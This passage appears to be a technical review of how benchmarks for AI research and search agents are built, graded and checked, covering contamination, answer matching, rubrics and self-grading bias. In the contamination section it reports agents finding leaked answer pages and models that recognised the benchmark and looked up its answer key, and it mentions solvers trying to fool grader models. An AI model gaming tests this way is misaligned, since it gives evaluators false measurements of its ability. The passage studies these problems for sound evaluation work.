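Removing the mass from the stem would make DADPS harder to recognise. But another linker that needs different conditions might also outperform azobenzene and cause no unwanted modifications, and the question would then have two right answers.

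#### Too much obfuscation

LoHoSearch has 544 questions, and Zhao and colleagues designed its pipeline to make clues vague without letting in a second answer. They treated the links between 7.6 million Wikipedia pages as a network of facts. In one of their two designs, the pipeline chooses an answer and three clues. Each clue must fit more than three things of the same type, any two clues together must leave more than one candidate, and all three must leave only the answer. For the moss, with letters standing for species and E for *Exemplum aridum*, the clues might be:

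| Clue | Species that fit |
|---|---|
| It grows in the northern dunes. | E, P, Q, T |
| It has red spore capsules. | E, P, R, U |
| A certain botanist named it. | E, Q, R, V |

The first two clues leave E and P, the first and last leave E and Q, and the last two leave E and R. A solver needs all three clues to identify E.

The guarantee covers only the links in Wikipedia, though, and a species may grow in the dunes even if its Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. A language model also turns each link into a vaguer description, so "a certain botanist" might become "a scientist who collected beetles", which fits more people. The pipeline uses a search engine and a language model to check that no description reveals the hidden name.

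The pipeline then has several search agents attempt each finished question. If an agent's answer differs from the key, a judge checks whether that answer also meets all the question's conditions. If it does, the pipeline drops the question. This check can catch ambiguities that the writer missed, but it is weakest for the hardest questions, where agents may not find any good candidate answers.

Human reviewers confirmed that 70.8% of the questions had only one answer. For the other 29.2%, they found no alternative but could not rule one out. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 34.74%. Most of its failures are probably real errors, but an agent that found a second valid answer would lose marks for it.

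### Answer keys on the web

The people who scored above 90% on leaked LitQA2 questions found the copies through Google, and an agent can do the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks in the logs of Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three levels:

| What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
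|---|---|
| Links to pages that host the benchmark or similar exam questions | Patterns in the web addresses |
| A page with the question's wording or its original context, but no answer | The longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
| A page with both the question and its answer | A language model reads the page |

On MedMCQA, an older set, the agent found the answer to 24% of the questions. On the other five sets, the share ranged from about 1% to 8%. The share also depends on the agent. Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers for about 3% of the questions in another set, MedQA, while Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

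How much the leaks raise scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues estimate an effect of up to 4%, citing 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where no benchmark pages appeared in its search results. But it found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap could be due to chance or to differences between the questions.

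On MedMCQA, the agent did better when no benchmark pages appeared in its search results, probably because it searches more on hard questions and so finds more of these pages. Comparing groups of questions can therefore hide the effect of leaks as well as exaggerate it.

A better method is to block the leaks and run the same questions again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. With the leaked pages blocked, the agents still got eight of the 11 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, of which only five remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both drops were small, but the reruns covered only the leaks that the earlier check had missed.

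An agent may also search for the benchmark's answer key. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) cites a report that leading models have identified the benchmark they were taking and found its answers. A heavily obfuscated question, such as one that describes a moss by the hobbies of the botanist who named it, may make this more likely because it is easier to recognize as a test question.

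Developers need to adapt the definition of a leak for questions written from papers. Wang and colleagues count finding the article behind a question as contamination, because the agent can then skip the reasoning that a medical exam should test. But finding that article is the task in a test like LitQA2, so it shouldn't count as a leak there.

### Protecting the test

Developers have four main defences: keeping the questions private, blocking websites, using a fixed set of documents, and writing new questions.

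Private questions can't appear in search results unless someone leaks them. But outsiders can't check the answer keys, and outsiders exposed many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. A private collection also doesn't prevent keyword matching. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the internal records of an X-ray facility at Argonne. A basic system using BM25 keyword search recovered 63.8% of the essential facts, compared with 65.5% to 70.3% for more elaborate systems.

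Blocking websites is easy and lets agents keep using the live web, but the list of blocked sites is always incomplete. Copies of medical questions turn up on forums and exam-preparation sites as well as on dataset hosts. Publishing the agents' search logs would let others look for leaks the developers missed.

A fixed collection of documents, like the one AstaBench uses, also keeps agents from finding answer keys on the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for BrowseComp's questions. Scores still depend on the search tool. In that study, every agent was more accurate with a tool that matches by meaning than with BM25. But *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) split the same documents into passages and found that BM25 usually did better. Testers comparing models therefore need to keep the search tool and passage length the same too.

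Writing new questions makes old answer keys useless, but each new batch can introduce errors. Lee and colleagues' pipeline generates questions on demand from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and computes the answers with a program. Human reviewers judged only 76% of the questions and answers valid, and outdated database entries caused 35% of the errors. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers must rerun older models before they can measure progress.

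For tests written from papers, the best combination is probably a fixed, dated collection and new questions for each round. The collection excludes both the answer key and the press release, and developers can publish each set of questions after use so that others can check it.

### Should a search test resist search?

arXivDoc drops any query whose paper reaches the top five search results. This makes sense for comparing search programs, since a query that BM25 can handle won't show what better programs add. In a test of agents, the same rule would remove many questions that scientists really ask. A biologist who types "desert moss drying gene" and gets the right paper first has searched well, but the rule would drop that query.

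Real users seldom disguise what they are searching for. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes 1,000 queries from users of a Danish question-answering system. Half had five words or fewer, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. People do sometimes remember a finding but forget the name that goes with it, so obfuscated questions are somewhat realistic. They also test how long an agent can keep a search going, which easy questions cannot. But a test made only of obfuscated questions would measure the ability to solve riddles as well as to search the literature.

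Some developers check that a search can succeed. *MiroEval* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps a draft question only if a live web search for it returns at least three results from at least two sites. Of 180 drafts, 152 passed. The pipeline then removes questions that a model can answer well enough without searching. After hiding some of the equations, SciResearcher adds search hints to its computational questions so that an agent has a fair chance of finding the right paper.

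If a test covers both searching and reading, its pipeline can run a few likely queries, show a solver only the titles and snippets from the results page, and drop the question if the solver gets it right. The stem can then name *Exemplum aridum* and ask for something that only a table in the paper contains, such as which of the other three mutants recovered most slowly. An agent can find the paper in seconds but still has to read the table. As with LitQA2, testers can also check which paper the agent used, to tell whether it failed to find the right paper or failed to understand it.

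## Would written answers be better than options?

Lucky guesses are rare when solvers have to write the answer themselves, because most questions have many possible answers. Solvers also can't rule out weak wrong options, pick the option that looks different, or notice that their own result isn't on the list and try again. Guessing can still work when a question has few possible answers. For example, an agent that never opens the table has a one-in-three chance of guessing which of three mutants recovered most slowly.

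Writing an answer is also closer to how people use models. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) estimates that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for an evaluation or a comparison, the tasks that most resemble choosing an option.

The main disadvantage of written answers is that they can't be graded exactly. A program can easily grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters, but a right written answer to the moss question could be "gene C", the gene's formal name or the name of the protein it encodes. A person or a model has to decide which of these to accept, and will sometimes get it wrong.

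Grading errors and lucky guesses both shrink the score gap between models. If two models differ by ten points in knowledge, blind guessing among four options reduces the gap to 7.5 points. With written answers, a grader that rejects a share *r* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones reduces it to 10 × (1 − *r* − *f*) points, or nine points if both error rates are 5%. Written answers would therefore separate the models better than four options as long as the two error rates add up to less than 25%. This assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. A grader that favours one model's style could rank the weaker model first.

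Solvers can still decline to answer. In the open-answer version of LitQA2 in *EMBL AI Librarian*, GPT-5.4 with the literature search tool attempted 95.6% of the questions and got 82.6% of those right. When it answered from memory, it attempted every question but got most of them wrong.

### LABBench2's literature tasks

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, comes from Edison Scientific, a company that shares researchers with FutureHouse. In the February 2026 launch announcement, Laurent lists dropping multiple choice as one of the improvements.

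LitQA3, the successor to LitQA2, has 168 open questions. Most are new, and the rest are LitQA2 questions, reworded where they didn't work without options. Laurent and colleagues hired writers who held or were working towards doctorates in biology or related fields, and gave them papers or let them choose their own. Other hired experts and the company's staff reviewed each question over several rounds, checking that the answer was correct and in the source, and that the stem contained enough information to find the paper. Checking the stem matters more in an open test, because options often supply useful search terms, such as the names of four genes.

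The figure questions, FigQA2, are all new and come in three versions. In the image version, the solver receives the figure, as in LAB-Bench. In the paper version, it receives the whole PDF and has to find the right figure. In the retrieval version, it receives only the question and has to find the paper too. TableQA2 does the same for tables. The writers had to make sure the paper's main text didn't give away the answer.

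*Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding of this kind. Many researchers credited one component of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with much of its success. A chart in the AlphaFold2 paper shows that removing this component made only a modest difference, but the text doesn't mention this.

The table gives the best scores on Laurent and colleagues' public leaderboard, last updated on 23 March 2026 according to Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances* page.

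| Task | Questions | What the solver receives | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 (papers) | 168 | The question | 85.1% |
| PatentQA (patents) | 121 | The question | 90.9% |
| TrialQA (clinical trials) | 120 | The question | 93.3% |
| SuppQA2 (papers' supplementary files) | 125 | The question | 36.8% |
| SourceQualQA (excluded studies) | 150 | A study's identifier and a research question | 90.0% |
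| FigQA2, image | 101 | The figure | 66.3% |
| FigQA2, paper | 101 | The PDF | 64.4% |
| FigQA2, retrieval | 101 | The question | 42.6% |
| TableQA2, image | 100 | The table as an image | 95.0% |
| TableQA2, paper | 100 | The PDF | 88.0% |
| TableQA2, retrieval | 100 | The question | 70.0% |

SourceQualQA would be hard to write with options. Its material comes from 100 systematic reviews, in which experts collect all the studies on a medical question and explain why they left some out. The solver has to say why the experts excluded a particular study, but a study can have several faults and the experts may have recorded only one. A solver that names another real fault could therefore be marked wrong.

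The highest average on Edison's leaderboard is 60.9%, for GPT-5.2 with tools, but newer models probably do better. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports LABBench2 scores of 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.2% for Claude Opus 5, citing Google's launch table. Zeeb doesn't say which tasks or tools these scores cover, so better models may not account for all of the difference.

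Open questions can leak too. White and colleagues warn that many of their benchmark questions are already on the internet.

### Why scores fell from LAB-Bench

Laurent and colleagues found that models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the older benchmark, on the kinds of task that both cover. This gap doesn't show how much the options had inflated the old scores, because almost everything else changed too. Most of the questions are new. The database questions ask for more obscure entries, the laboratory protocols are longer, and the cloning tasks require a complete experimental plan instead of an answer about one part of it.

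The figure questions show how much these other changes can matter. GPT-5.2 scored highest on all three versions, which all require a written answer. It scored 66.3% with the figure in front of it and 42.6% when it had to find the paper first. Having to find the paper lowered its score by about 24 points with no change in answer format, nearly as much as the smallest drop between the two benchmarks.

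LitQA3 has no options, yet the best model scores 85.1% on it. *BioMedArena* (2026) reports that six Gemini and Claude models averaged 75% to 93% on LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA before it added its own tools. The same models averaged about 26% on FigQA2 with those tools, which could handle only text. These scores seem to depend more on what the solver has to find and read than on whether it sees options.

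Measuring the effect of the format requires asking the same questions with and without options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with GPQA Diamond in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, after removing questions that made no sense without their options. Without options, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model they tested got about 60% right. All the models were from 2025 or earlier.

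Blind guessing explains only part of that. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without options and guesses among four options on the rest should score 70%. These models scored above 80%, so the options must have helped in other ways, for example by letting the models rule out some answers or recognise one they couldn't have produced.

### Matching an answer to a reference

Chandak and colleagues graded the written answers by answer matching. The solver receives only the question and writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the reference answer is "gene C", the matcher should accept "the moss needs gene C to keep its membranes intact" and reject "gene B or gene C". This requires no knowledge of botany, although the matcher may need to recognise another name for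 the gene.

Grading a written answer against a reference is easier than the usual task of a judge model, which is given only the question and the reply and so has to determine the correct answer itself.

The researchers first compared grading methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can check the final answers exactly. MATH also has a multiple-choice version. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the problems at the hardest level and measured, question by question, how well each grading method agreed with the program.

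They used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share *p* of the answers and would agree on a share *e* by chance, π = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the graders mark half of all answers as correct, *e* is 0.5, and agreeing on 90% of answers gives a π of 0.8.

| Grading method | Agreement with the exact program (π) |
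|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Solver sees one option at a time and accepts or rejects it | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Solver sees no options, and the program picks the one it finds most probable | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the exact program, the solver had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer. Showing one option at a time gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often gave the solver credit for the wrong questions. A method can therefore get a model's average about right and still be a poor guide to which questions the model can answer.

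People had to check the answers written in ordinary language. They graded replies from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, using web search and calculators and spending more than a minute on each reply. Recent models that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even a small Qwen3 model came close. Models that judged replies without the reference did worse. For the strongest of these judges, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

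However, the human graders also worked from the recorded answer. The study shows that a matcher can grade like a person with the answer key, but not what happens when the key is wrong. Grounding is no less important with written answers, because if the key is wrong, the person and the matcher would both reject a correct reply, and a judge that accepted it would be counted as mistaken.

Changing the format also changed the rankings. Several open models, including Gemma-3 27B, fell on MMLU-Pro, while some of OpenAI's models rose. Using a different matcher barely changed the order.

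Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and with some matchers it cost less. Models write longer replies when given options, because they often solve the problem first and then, if their result isn't listed, start again or go through the options one by one. The saving from shorter replies without options roughly covered the cost of the matcher.

A model that grades written answers can also refuse to mark some of them, which can't happen with an answer sheet. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, reports a rerun of GPT-5.2 on LitQA3 in June 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. GPT-5.2 scored 79.9%, close to the 81.5% in the original results. But the grader refused to mark nine of the 168 answers, and the rerun left them out of the score. With them included, the score would be 75.6% if all nine were wrong and 81.0% if all were right.

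Chandak and colleagues also did not test what happens when a solver tries to fool the matcher, for example with a vague reply or one that names several answers. This omission matters more once developers train models to score well. The researchers suggest also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with a matcher.

### Stems that need their options

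A pipeline can't convert an old multiple-choice test just by deleting the options. Suppose the moss question reads, "Which of the following genes does *Exemplum aridum* need to recover from two days of drying?" With genes A, B, C and D as options, only C is right. The question still looks complete without the options and the words "of the following", but a plant probably needs many genes to survive drying. A solver might name gene E, which another group found just as important, and a matcher with "gene C" as its reference would mark that answer wrong.

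The options limited the question to four genes, so the new stem has to do that instead: "Botanists switched off four genes in *Exemplum aridum*, one at a time. Plants without one of these genes never recovered from two days of drying. Which gene was it?" This version has one answer, and a solver that hasn't read the paper doesn't know what the four genes are.

Some stems can't be fixed this way. For example, "Which of these best explains the result?" can only be answered by comparing the options.

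Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single correct answer. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, where unique answers are more common. A converted test may therefore cover a different mix of subjects from the original, which is another reason not to compare the two scores directly. For questions with a few right answers, the researchers suggest storing all of them as references. An agent that writes questions from papers could record these answers while it still has access to the paper, along with any alternative names and how precise a number has to be.

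### Grading longer answers with rubrics

Matching works when the answer is a name, a number or a short statement, but it works badly for a question like "What is known about how mosses survive drying?", where a good answer makes several points and may leave out others. For these questions, test writers use a rubric, a list of points that a grader looks for separately.

Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of such questions, also called *ResearchQA* but unrelated to Imran and Solanky's test. They took both the questions and the rubrics from survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic. Survey writers have already decided which findings and comparisons matter, which is much of what a rubric writer would have to do.

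The pipeline uses one model, GPT-4.1-mini, for most of the work:

1. It finds survey articles in leading journals and conferences and drops sections that are very short or cite fewer than three sources.
2. For each remaining section, the model summarises the content as a tree of questions with supporting sentences. From this it writes one question and a reference answer, which must draw on at least three sentences.
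3. The model scores each question for whether it makes sense alone and how much good answers could vary. The pipeline drops questions that depend on their source or are too open.
4. The model writes one set of rubric items from the question and the reference answer, and another from the question alone. It merges the two, removes duplicates and keeps up to eight of the most important items.

The result is 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 160,000 rubric items. One question is how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its reasoning with numbers. Two of its rubric items are whether the answer discusses the correlation between the two and whether it mentions a "performance gap" described in a particular 2022 paper. A grader gives each item 0 to 4 points. An answer that earns 20 of the 32 points on eight items has a coverage of 62.5%.

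Thirty-one people who had doctorates or were working towards them, nearly half of them specialists in language processing, checked samples. They rated 96% of the questions as at least slightly likely to reflect what a researcher would want to know, but few as very likely. They thought 87% of the rubric items deserved at least a sentence in the answer.

GPT-4.1-mini's grades agreed moderately with the experts', with an item-by-item correlation of 0.63. Its average was close to theirs, but it marked items as completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts. When experts chose the better of two answers, they agreed with one another 84% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them 71% of the time without the rubric and 74% with it. Even with a rubric, a model grading long answers is much less reliable than one matching short answers to a reference.

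Rubrics of this kind also reward length, because an answer gains points for what it includes and loses none for padding or mistakes. Yifei and colleagues normally ask for about 250 words. When they removed that instruction, the average answer from Perplexity's research agent grew from 267 words to 1,431. Its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%, which a test without a word limit would have counted as better research.

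Some items are too narrow as well. About 8% check whether the answer cites a specific paper, and even Perplexity's agent, the best system in the study, did not get full marks on 89% of these. Some of those answers may have cited other papers that support the point equally well.

Experts can write better rubrics, but the work takes many people. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a set of biology tasks with 19,020 expert-written criteria. The project involved 173 contributing scientists and 453 expert reviewers. *ResearchQA* used a small model to write all of its criteria, and it has about eight times as many.

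### When to keep the options

Balepur and colleagues criticise multiple choice at length, but they would keep it for testing comprehension and for tasks that consist of comparing answers, such as judging other models' replies or ranking search results. A biologist who can study only one of four candidate genes must also choose from a fixed set of options.

Options also suit questions that have no single correct answer but do have a clear best one among a few alternatives, like the question about the best explanation. They are also useful when a test has to give the same result every time, because they don't need a grader model, which could change, refuse or be fooled. Well-made wrong options can also show which mistake a solver made.

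These advantages depend on checking the distractors and reporting options-only and closed-book scores alongside the main score. Balepur and colleagues also recommend scoring rules from education that discourage guessing. A test can deduct marks for wrong answers or ask solvers how confident they are in each option.

They also propose a mixed format, in which the solver picks an option and explains its choice. In their example, the question is what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The solver picks "fuel" but explains that they are forms of energy, which is the right answer. An ordinary test would mark the solver as not knowing the answer, when it knew the answer but chose the wrong option. The drawback is that somebody has to grade the explanations.

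A pipeline that writes questions from papers could get most of the benefits of both formats by writing questions that can be answered without options and storing checked wrong options with them. Testers would use written answers for the main score, then run the same questions again with options. The difference between the two scores would show how much the options help each model, which nobody can work out from the drop in scores between LAB-Bench and LABBench2.

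## How good are the finished questions?

Even thorough automatic checks can miss bad questions, so some developers have people review the finished set. The results depend a good deal on who the reviewers are and what they look for.

### Reviewing a sample

Zheng and colleagues published one of the more detailed reviews of SciResearcher's questions. They randomly selected 50 questions about findings and 50 with calculated answers. Three postgraduate researchers in AI for science judged each question on three yes-or-no criteria, and the majority decided. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval for each pass rate, based on a sample of 50.

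| Criterion | Questions about findings | Questions with calculated answers |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the question | 98% (90–100%) | 86% (74–93%) |
| The answer is correct and unique | 94% (84–98%) | 94% (84–98%) |
| No shortcut avoids the evidence | 82% (69–90%) | 96% (87–99%) |

These ranges are wide. In a set of 1,000 questions, a 94% pass rate would mean 60 faulty answers, but the sample is consistent with anywhere from about 20 to about 160.

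A good test question has to meet all three criteria, and the published figures don't show how many did. The reviewers recorded 13 failures among the questions about findings: one for evidence, three for answers and nine for shortcuts. The share of these questions that met all three criteria is therefore between 74%, if no question failed more than one, and 82%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. For the questions with calculated answers, the range is 76% to 86%.

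The reviewers' agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several graders and corrects for chance. If each reviewer approved 90% of the questions, two of them would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and a kappa of 0.45 would mean that they actually agreed about 90% of the time. Most of that agreement would be on approvals. When one reviewer found a fault, a second would find it only about half of the time. A question still passed if only one of the three reviewers noticed a subtle fault.

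Among the questions with calculated answers, seven failed because the cited paper had no suitable model for the scenario, as with the question about glucose pathways. Only two failed for having a shortcut, so at least five passed that criterion even though their paper lacked the model they needed. This is puzzling because Zheng and colleagues define a shortcut as a way to answer correctly without the required evidence, and a solver can presumably do without a paper that doesn't fit. The reviewers may have looked only for tricks that avoid the calculation. The 96% pass rate is probably too favourable for a test of finding papers.

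A leftover shortcut in a training question only slightly reduces the practice a model gets, but in a test question it can hide a difference between agents. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the questions that need two searches and another solves 50%. The second agent has more chemistry knowledge, so it recognises the hidden molecule in the 18% of questions with shortcuts and gets 95% of those right, while the first still gets 60%. Their overall scores are 60% and 58%, so a ten-point difference in the skill the test should measure appears as a two-point difference.

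### Reviewing every question

Lee and colleagues had people check all 354 questions that DRBencher had built from public databases. They judged 76% of them valid overall, ranging from 66% in finance to 86% in geophysics. The overall figure is close to the share of SciResearcher's questions that could have passed all three criteria, although the reviewers judged different things.

A program recomputes every answer as a check, so most of the 86 faults lay elsewhere:

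- 30 came from outdated or incorrect database entries.
- 24 were ambiguous questions, for example with a description that fitted more than one thing.
- 19 contained something that the language model had invented or overstated. The database recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, for example, and the question said that the organism produced it.
- 9 identified the wrong thing.
- 4 gave one thing a property that belonged to another. One question put a mountain pass on the boundary of the Uri Alps, but it was the range containing the pass that shared this boundary.

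Recomputing the answer can't reveal that a description fits two mountains, or that a number is outdated if the program reads the same entry again.

The reviewers had at least five years' experience with this kind of work, but they often disagreed. On 159 questions that two of them judged independently, they gave the same verdict 76.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. When one reviewer rejected a question, the other also rejected it less than half the time. The first author settled every case and wrote a reason for each, so the 76% partly reflects the judgement of someone who helped build the generator.

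### Trying the questions on readers

Educational researchers can also measure how well a question works by giving it to students. Tian, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, did this for ReQUESTA, a team of GPT-5 agents that plan, write, check and revise questions for reading tests. They compared the agents' questions with ones GPT-5 wrote from a single short prompt. Each method produced 100 questions on the same 20 textbook passages of about 400 words each. Two experts rated the questions without knowing their source, and 572 adults answered some of them with the passages in view.

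| Measure | ReQUESTA | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from readers | 79% | 90% |
| Discrimination | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Relevance to the passage's main points (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.12 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 3.02 | 3.39 |
| Plausibility of the distractors (1–4) | 3.17 | 2.63 |

A question's discrimination is the share of the best quarter of readers who answer it correctly minus the share of the worst quarter who do. Good questions have high discrimination because they separate strong readers from weak ones.

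The difference in discrimination may come mostly from difficulty, though. If 90% of readers get a question right, its discrimination can't exceed about 0.39, even if all the wrong answers come from the worst quarter of readers. At 79%, the limit is about 0.86. Both sets of questions scored a little under half their limit. Tian and colleagues also gave the single prompt no advice on writing distractors, so better instructions might have produced some of the same improvement as the agents.

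The experts found every answer in both sets correct. This is better than SciResearcher's result, but writing a question about a 400-word textbook passage is much easier than writing one that combines several research papers. The study also doesn't show how well the questions would test models. Readers who find a distractor plausible may be missing a clue that a model would notice.

### Can a model do the reviewing?

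Expert reviews are slow, so most pipelines have a language model check each question. In *CODE-GEN*, Duan, Nwanganga and Wang tested how well this works. In their system, GPT-4.1 writes questions about short Python programs and GPT-5-mini judges them on seven criteria. Six experienced programming teachers then reviewed 288 questions and said whether they agreed with each verdict.

The validator did well on criteria it could check against course material or by running code. It and the teacher both judged that 98.6% of the questions fitted the course. They both approved the distractors in only 79.9%. The validator also approved the distractors in another 45 questions (15.6%), but the teacher considered them poor. It rejected the distractors in only 13 questions, so even if all those rejections were right, it caught fewer than a quarter of the poor sets.

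The validator approved a set of distractors that nobody with a little knowledge would choose. One teacher called them "obviously wrong" and suggested better ones, based on how beginners confuse two Python commands, one that removes an item from a list by its position and another that removes it by its value.

It also rejected some good questions. When the correct answer was the number 2, listed as the first option, it worked out the answer correctly but then read "2" as meaning the second option.

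The true error rates may be higher. The teachers saw the validator's verdict and reasons beside each question, and disagreeing took extra work because they had to explain why. Also, only one teacher checked each question.

#### Revising until the verifier approves

An unreliable verifier does more harm when the pipeline keeps revising a question until it passes. ReQUESTA's evaluator, for example, sends a question back with suggestions until the question meets a checklist or the process reaches a limit.

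Suppose a verifier detects a subtle fault 70% of the time, and each revision changes the wording without removing the fault. The question would have a 30% chance of passing at the first attempt and an 83% chance of passing within five (1 − 0.7⁵). Some revisions will remove the fault, so the real figure should be lower, but repeated attempts still select for questions that the verifier wrongly passes. For this reason, Duan and colleagues used a single attempt, and wanted to know how far they could trust the validator before adding a revision loop. Tian and colleagues plan to replace their evaluator with one tested against expert judgements.

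Keeping the rejected drafts would let a human reviewer compare the versions of a question that passed on, say, its fifth attempt, and see whether the fault had been fixed or had only become harder to notice.

### Do tests favour the model that wrote them?

A separate verifier model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the questions. The same problem arises when models take the test, because the model that wrote the questions may score well on them for reasons other than ability.

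#### Shared mistakes

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage for seven models. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test from a description of the task, and all seven took every test. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score to allow for differences in difficulty. They then subtracted the model's ratio on an established test with human-written questions, using MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding.

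On their own tests, the models gained an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, measured as fractions of the average score. If the average score is 60%, those are gains of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. Some of the models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, which inflates their scores on those questions and makes the bias look smaller than it is.

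The researchers then separated three possible causes:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The model rewords human-written questions but keeps the human keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topic | The model writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords them and supplies the keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | The model supplies the keys to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

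The causes overlap, since they add up to more than the total, but wrong answer keys clearly matter most. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and marks the wrong answer as correct in ten of them. When it takes the test, it answers 85 of the other 90 correctly and repeats seven of its ten mistakes, so it scores 92%, while a model that knows every answer scores 90%.

This effect should be smaller when a model writes questions from a paper, because it can read the answer instead of working it out. It can still misread the paper. In AgentHop, GPT-5.4 did about as well on another model's questions as on its own, which fits this expectation.

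#### Grading its own answers

A model can also favour its own output when it grades. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Luo. Each model translated all the texts into English, and the model that had written a text graded all three translations of it. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best. All the averages are below 2 because the models often tied.

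| Writer and grader | Place of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Place of GPT-4.1 | Place of Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first on the test it wrote and graded. To separate the effect of writing from that of grading, the researchers had an independent program score the translations. The models still did better on their own texts, but by less. Gemini's advantage over its average place in the other models' tests fell from 0.26 places to 0.12, GPT-4.1's from 0.29 to 0.24, and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.09. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from writing.

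The writing advantage came partly from repetition. In languages with little training text, each model tended to reuse its own phrases, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. A model translates its own odd text better than other models do. Xu and colleagues expect these patterns to be much weaker in languages that models write well, so questions written in English from scientific papers may show less of this bias. They also found self-preference in an open-ended chat task that involved no translation.

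The multiple-choice format removes the part that comes from grading. Matching short written answers to a reference should remove much of it too, because the grader's taste has less influence. Taste has the most influence when the grader judges a long answer on its general quality.

#### Mixing the writers

Yuan and colleagues used several models at each stage to reduce the bias. The models pool their topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. The final test takes more questions from models whose own tests give rankings similar to the combined test's. Across the experiments, the method raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833 and reduced the self-bias to almost zero.

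The method uses the models' consensus as a proxy for the truth. This removes mistakes that only one model makes but keeps any that most of them share. For questions written from papers, a passage that people can check is still a better basis for deciding which answer is correct.

A difficulty filter can turn the writing model's advantage into a disadvantage. DRBencher, for example, uses gpt-oss-120b both to write the questions and to remove those it can solve. To test the effect of this, Lee and colleagues filtered the same drafts with Llama 4 Maverick. The gpt-oss-120b filter kept 113 questions and the Llama 4 Maverick filter kept 193, with 89 in common. A program had computed the answers before either filter ran, so the recorded answers to those 89 had to be identical, though Lee and colleagues present the match as evidence that the answers don't depend on the filter. The more informative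 result is that Llama 4 Maverick solved 24 of the 113 questions that gpt-oss-120b could not solve.

It is therefore hard to predict whether a particular model will score higher or lower on a test because it wrote the questions. Developers can measure the effect by having two or three models write separate sets from the same papers and reporting every solver's score on each set. If a solver does unusually well on its own set, readers can see by how much.

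### Do generated tests rank models as expert tests do?

Even a test with some bad questions may put models in the right order, which is often all that its users want. The best-known evidence comes from Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, which describes a free tool from Hugging Face and the University of Illinois for turning any set of documents into a test. It works in four steps:

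1. Software converts the documents to text and splits them into passages by meaning, and a model summarises each whole document.
2. Several models each read a passage with the summary and write questions, answers and exact supporting quotes.
3. A program compares the quotes with the passage character by character and drops the question if the average match is 85% or less.
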